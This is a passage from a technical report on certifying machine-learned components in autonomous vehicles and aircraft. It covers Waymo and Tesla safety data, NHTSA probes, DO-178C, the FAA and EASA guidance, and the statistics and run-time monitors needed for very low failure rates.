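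Nobody can make the same calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Most of the public evidence on Tesla comes from individual crashes and investigations, and most of these cars are supposed to have a human driver supervising. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), reprinted from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, lists the grounds as 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car had entered an intersection on a red light. A year earlier, NHTSA had begun investigating about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility.

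More cases followed in 2026. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) covers a June crash that killed a resident. The driver told police that driver assistance had been on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes another death, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) adds three crashes. The published records for these have important details blacked out. "Engaged" doesn't mean that the software caused the crash, and the label covers both FSD and Tesla's older Autopilot.

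None of this settles which design is safer. Waymo's record reflects its software, but also its sensors, maps, choice of streets and the remote staff who advise its cars. Tesla's cars drive almost anywhere, rely mainly on cameras, and usually have a human supervisor who may not be paying attention.

### What American regulators check

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can later investigate and order a recall. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists what the audit will examine, including how much Tesla's certification relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a vehicle. That question concerns equipment and paperwork, and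 answering it does not require Tesla to show that the network keeps a safe distance.

NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. The speed rule is simple to write, but to follow it the car has to recognise that the zone is active.

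NHTSA also requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, but not the miles they drive. IIHS considers this data too poor to monitor a large expansion of their use, because its researchers had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and then judge by hand which crashes were comparable with those of human drivers.

### How many miles are enough?

Unlike a proof about RSS, crash statistics cover perception. If a car hits a pedestrian it failed to detect, the crash is counted whether or not anyone can define what a pedestrian looks like. But useful statistics require a lot of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, or about 30 million miles. A system with the same rate would have a 37% chance of driving 30 million miles without a fatal accident. Showing that a system was a thousand times safer would take at least 30 billion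 miles of driving.

Jackson and colleagues use a lower human rate, about one death per 100 million miles, and cite an estimate that a system would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Waymo has now driven almost that far, but the estimate assumes no deaths, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatalities.

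The estimate also assumes that the system stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code means restarting the count of miles from zero. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions and relies on a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by test results, to approve each new one. Restarting from zero seems too strict, because a long run of good releases is evidence that the approval process works, though it is weaker evidence about the latest release.

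An update that made the cars less safe would show up sooner in injury crashes than in deaths. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If an update doubled that rate, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would have about 27 such crashes in four weeks instead of 13. That difference is large enough to notice, but only after people had been hurt. The same fleet would take more than a year to drive the 275 million miles needed to assess the death rate, and the software would have changed again long before then.

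A written check is less affected by updates. As with the simulated rover's monitor, engineers can retrain the planner without invalidating the proof. If they retrain the perception system, the proof is still valid, but they need new evidence that the distances and speeds the proof relies on are right.

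## Aviation rules: what a regulator asks of a learned component

A regulator must approve an aircraft before an airline can fly it, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The regulator examines how engineers developed the aircraft's software as well as how it performs. Airborne software normally follows DO-178C, a standard that RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed in December 2011.

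Under this system, a safety assessment first assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or none (E). Level A software must meet 71 objectives, and level D software must meet 26.

Many of these objectives concern traceability. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for the software, and those into requirements detailed enough to code from. They record which lines of code implement each requirement and which tests check it. For the water tank, they would link "shut the valve at level 5 or above" to the line u = max(0, 5 − h) and to tests at levels just below 5, at 5 and just above 5.

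Engineers also trace each line of code back to a requirement. A stray line that opened the valve fully at a level of 4.2 would have no requirement behind it, so the programmer would have to justify or remove it. To find such lines, engineers measure which code the tests never ran. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

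The DO-333 supplement lets engineers submit a formal proof in place of some reviews and tests. The method must be sound, and they must justify every assumption. They must still run some tests on the real flight computer, because a proof about code doesn't cover the hardware.

### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, identifies where this fails. For a learned component, the links between requirements and implementation "are broken". The lowest-level requirements are the network itself, with perhaps thousands of weights, and no engineer can derive a weight from a requirement such as "do not turn towards the intruder" or trace one back to it.

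Measuring test coverage doesn't help find a network's errors, because the code that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a single input exercises nearly all of it. If the network outputs a wrong turn in some rare encounter, a reviewer won't find a stray line of code that causes it.

Once training has finished, the weights are a fixed description of a mathematical function, and the FAA regards turning that description into flight software as entirely traditional work. The only missing link is between the description and its purpose. The FAA is working with NASA and industry to explore an alternative in which the applicant argues that the stated intent is right, that the implementation meets it, and that anything else the implementation does is harmless. The FAA considers this last property, called innocuity, the hardest for AI.

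All this assumes that the network's weights stay fixed. The FAA treats components that keep learning in flight as a research topic. If a company retrains a network on data collected in service, the new version needs its own safety assurance, so the company can't release the frequent, lightly checked updates common in other software.

### What the European agency wants instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Applicants can use it in certification projects until formal rules exist. It relies on evidence about the data, the training and the trained network, which EASA calls learning assurance.

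The applicant first defines the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work, and shows that the training and test data represent that range. The trained network has to perform well on separate test data, remain stable when its inputs fluctuate, and cope with adverse conditions such as snow or fog. After converting the network for the aircraft's computer, engineers have to show that its behaviour has not changed beyond a stated tolerance. In service, a monitor has to detect inputs from outside the domain, and the applicant uses operating data to keep the safety assessment up to date.

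EASA also wants a bound on how much worse the network will do on new data than on its training data. One such bound comes from learning theory. With N training examples and a probability δ that the bound is wrong, the gap between the two error rates is less than

√((d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N).

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated a pattern the network can represent and tends to grow with the number of weights. If d is 10,000, which is low for a camera network, then a million examples and δ = 5% give a bound of 23 percentage points. Reducing the bound to 0.1 points would take about 170 billion examples.

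EASA acknowledges that these bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a large separate test set. If a network makes no errors on N independent test images, its error rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. EASA warns that such figures are averages, and TaxiNet's results on bright and dark images show how much performance in particular lighting can differ from the average.

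For now, EASA excludes learned components at levels A and B, because experience is limited and nobody has worked out how to meet some of the harder objectives at those levels. The second issue also excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train Aurora and Pensieve. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present, and took comments until 12 August.

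### Draft rules and standards

None of these documents is yet a binding rule on learned components. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that would apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. The work builds on the second issue of the concept paper, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the task. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In a status paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still describes NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and does not mention a second one.

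The proposal sets out what evidence an applicant needs, and an industry standard is meant to describe how to produce it. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE have been writing that standard together since 2019, under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes a process in which engineers first design and validate the model. They then implement it and verify it on the target hardware, relying heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254. Regulators are expected to accept compliance with the standard as compliance with their own rules.

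The standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

The FAA has no comparable list of objectives. It agrees criteria with each applicant in an "issue paper" for the specific project and plans to generalise from these papers later. Its roadmap scheduled the first position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but gave no date for general guidance. In 2024, the FAA estimated that internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned components might take three to five years.

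### Two components, item by item

The collision-avoidance networks take a few numerical inputs and have a reference table, while TaxiNet takes camera images. The table below shows what kind of evidence could satisfy each of EASA's main technical objectives in both cases.

| Objective | Collision-avoidance networks | Taxiing camera |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the operating domain | Ranges on a few numbers | A description in words, such as "daylight, dry runway" |
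| Representative data | Every state in the table | Statistics on a sample of images |
| Performance on new inputs | Proof, one cell at a time | Statistics |
| Stability under sensor noise | Proof over the whole domain | Proof around single images, statistics elsewhere |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | Proof, given bounds on sensor errors | Statistics |
| Same behaviour after conversion | Proof | Proof in principle |
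| Detect inputs outside the domain | A few comparisons | Statistics, usually on a second learned model |

A computer that evaluates a million states per second could compare the collision networks with all 120 million table entries in two minutes. Between entries, an applicant could require the network to return the advisory stored at one of the surrounding grid points. Checking this would take roughly 120 million verifier queries, or about two hours of processor time at the rate Julian and Kochenderfer achieved for HorizontalCAS, though larger networks would take longer. The requirement would certainly fail in some grid cells, and the applicant would have to show that these failures are harmless or use the table in those cells.

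EASA considers formal methods promising for robustness but "limited to local evaluations". That limit applies to networks that process camera images, where the only proofs cover the neighbourhoods of particular images. It does not apply to a network with five inputs, because local proofs can cover its whole domain. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls formal verification intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but recent verifiers have proved or disproved properties of much larger networks. For cameras, the lack of a specification is a bigger problem than network size.

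The conversion objective is an exception because it can be specified completely, for example by requiring that the on-board network's output differ from the trained network's by at most 0.01 for every possible array of pixels. This specification compares two functions, so it doesn't depend on what a runway looks like. EASA expects formal methods to be necessary for this objective, but proving the bound for a large network may be too slow.

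For the collision-avoidance networks, agreement with the lookup table is only a proxy for safety. EASA leaves the question of whether aircraft collide to the safety assessment of the whole system, where a closed-loop proof would be strong evidence.

### Industrial trials

Describing the input domain takes care even when the inputs are numerical. Liu's *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* reports on case studies from the avionics company Collins Aerospace. Engineers commonly take the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and let each input vary independently within its range. The resulting domain includes combinations of inputs that cannot occur, and a counterexample based on one of these is useless for certification.

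Altitude and air pressure, for example, don't vary independently. Between sea level and 10 kilometres, pressure in a standard atmosphere falls from about 101 to 26 kilopascals. If the verifier treats the two inputs as independent, it has to consider every pressure in that range at 5 kilometres, where the standard value is 54. Liu instead uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the data points. At 5 kilometres the hull spans only about 54 to 64 kilopascals, and verifiers can handle it directly because its boundaries are flat. But the hull depends on the data. A real flight condition more extreme than any recorded one falls outside it, so the proof doesn't cover that condition and the system needs a monitor to detect it.

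Airbus's runway-object classifier, described earlier, was another industrial trial. Engineers are also preparing simpler components for use in flight, such as the one in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026).

### Has anyone approved one?

What a regulator asks of a learned component depends partly on what counts as learned. The FAA's roadmap says that ACAS X, whose tables are already in aviation standards, uses risk models "developed through machine learning". But engineers calculated those tables by dynamic programming, so they count as an engineered controller in this report.

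Among publicly known neural networks, a traffic detector from the Swiss company Daedalean has come closest to certification. It finds other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot of a small aeroplane. Daedalean applied for approval in December 2021, and by April 2022 EASA and the FAA had both issued project-specific papers on it. The company planned to have it certified at level C in 2023 and to follow it in 2024 with a level B system that could land the aircraft in an emergency. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* gave early 2025 as the detector's expected certification date. At the 2025 Paris Airshow, Daedalean's Bas Gouverneur told Scerri that the company had developed a certification method with the two agencies.

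Agreeing on a method does not mean that a component has been approved, and neither the FAA's roadmap nor EASA's September 2026 paper names an approved airborne neural network. The traffic detector is a sensible first candidate because a pilot who gets no alert can still look for traffic through the window.

### One failure in a billion hours

For large aeroplanes, regulators want a catastrophic failure to be less likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Suppose a component fails at a constant rate λ per hour. The probability of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, after seeing no failures, an applicant needs

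e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

| Effect of failure | Usual level | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |

A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to reach 3 billion hours. A single failure would raise the required total to 4.7 billion. A thousand computers simulating flight at 100 times real speed would reach 3 billion hours in under three and a half years, but the result would apply only to the simulator's mix of weather, traffic and faults.

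For level C, a hundred aircraft could collect the necessary hours in a year. Statistics can therefore support a claim at levels C and D. EASA currently accepts only these levels, though it gives other reasons for the limit.

Statistical evidence cannot justify a level A network, as critics say, but conventional software doesn't have 3 billion hours of testing behind it either. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, and regulators accept level A code because of how strictly engineers developed and checked it. A learned network lacks the chain from requirement to code, so the case for its safety has to rely on statistics more than the case for conventional software ever did. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA wants a cautious estimate of how often each kind of network failure will occur, though it concedes that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is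 challenging.

### Are the rules too strict?

The opposite complaint is that the rules keep out useful systems because of how engineers built them. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an interviewee named Ford argues for verifying each function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". The FAA says uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to adoption. Excluding these systems could also reduce safety. In simulation, the first network to replace the ACAS Xu table led to fewer near collisions than the table did.

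Ford's principle is sound where someone can check the behaviour. If a component has only a few numerical inputs, a verifier can examine the whole input domain, and a ban at levels A and B seems hard to defend once there is a closed-loop proof that assumes realistic limits on sensor errors and other aircraft. If the component takes camera images, nearly all the evidence about its behaviour comes from samples, so the limit follows from the arithmetic of sampling. The FAA is more flexible at the bottom of the scale. It says level D may be appropriate on small drones even for a system whose failure could cause loss of control.

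With a run-time monitor, camera systems could in principle qualify for the higher levels. If a network produces a dangerous output at most once in 100,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses at most one in 10,000 of those outputs, then a dangerous output gets past the monitor at most once in a billion hours. The FAA is studying such designs, and asks why the backup should not be the primary system if it can guarantee safety. The usual answer for Simplex designs is that the backup is safe but wasteful, as when a rover brakes whenever there is uncertainty.

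The monitor's miss rate is harder to establish. By the same arithmetic, testers would need to see the monitor catch about 30,000 dangerous outputs without a miss. If one occurs every 100,000 hours, collecting that many in service would take 3 billion hours. Engineers can provoke failures artificially, but then they have to show that real failures are similar. Otherwise they have to prove that the monitor works, which for a taxiing aircraft again requires a second source of position.
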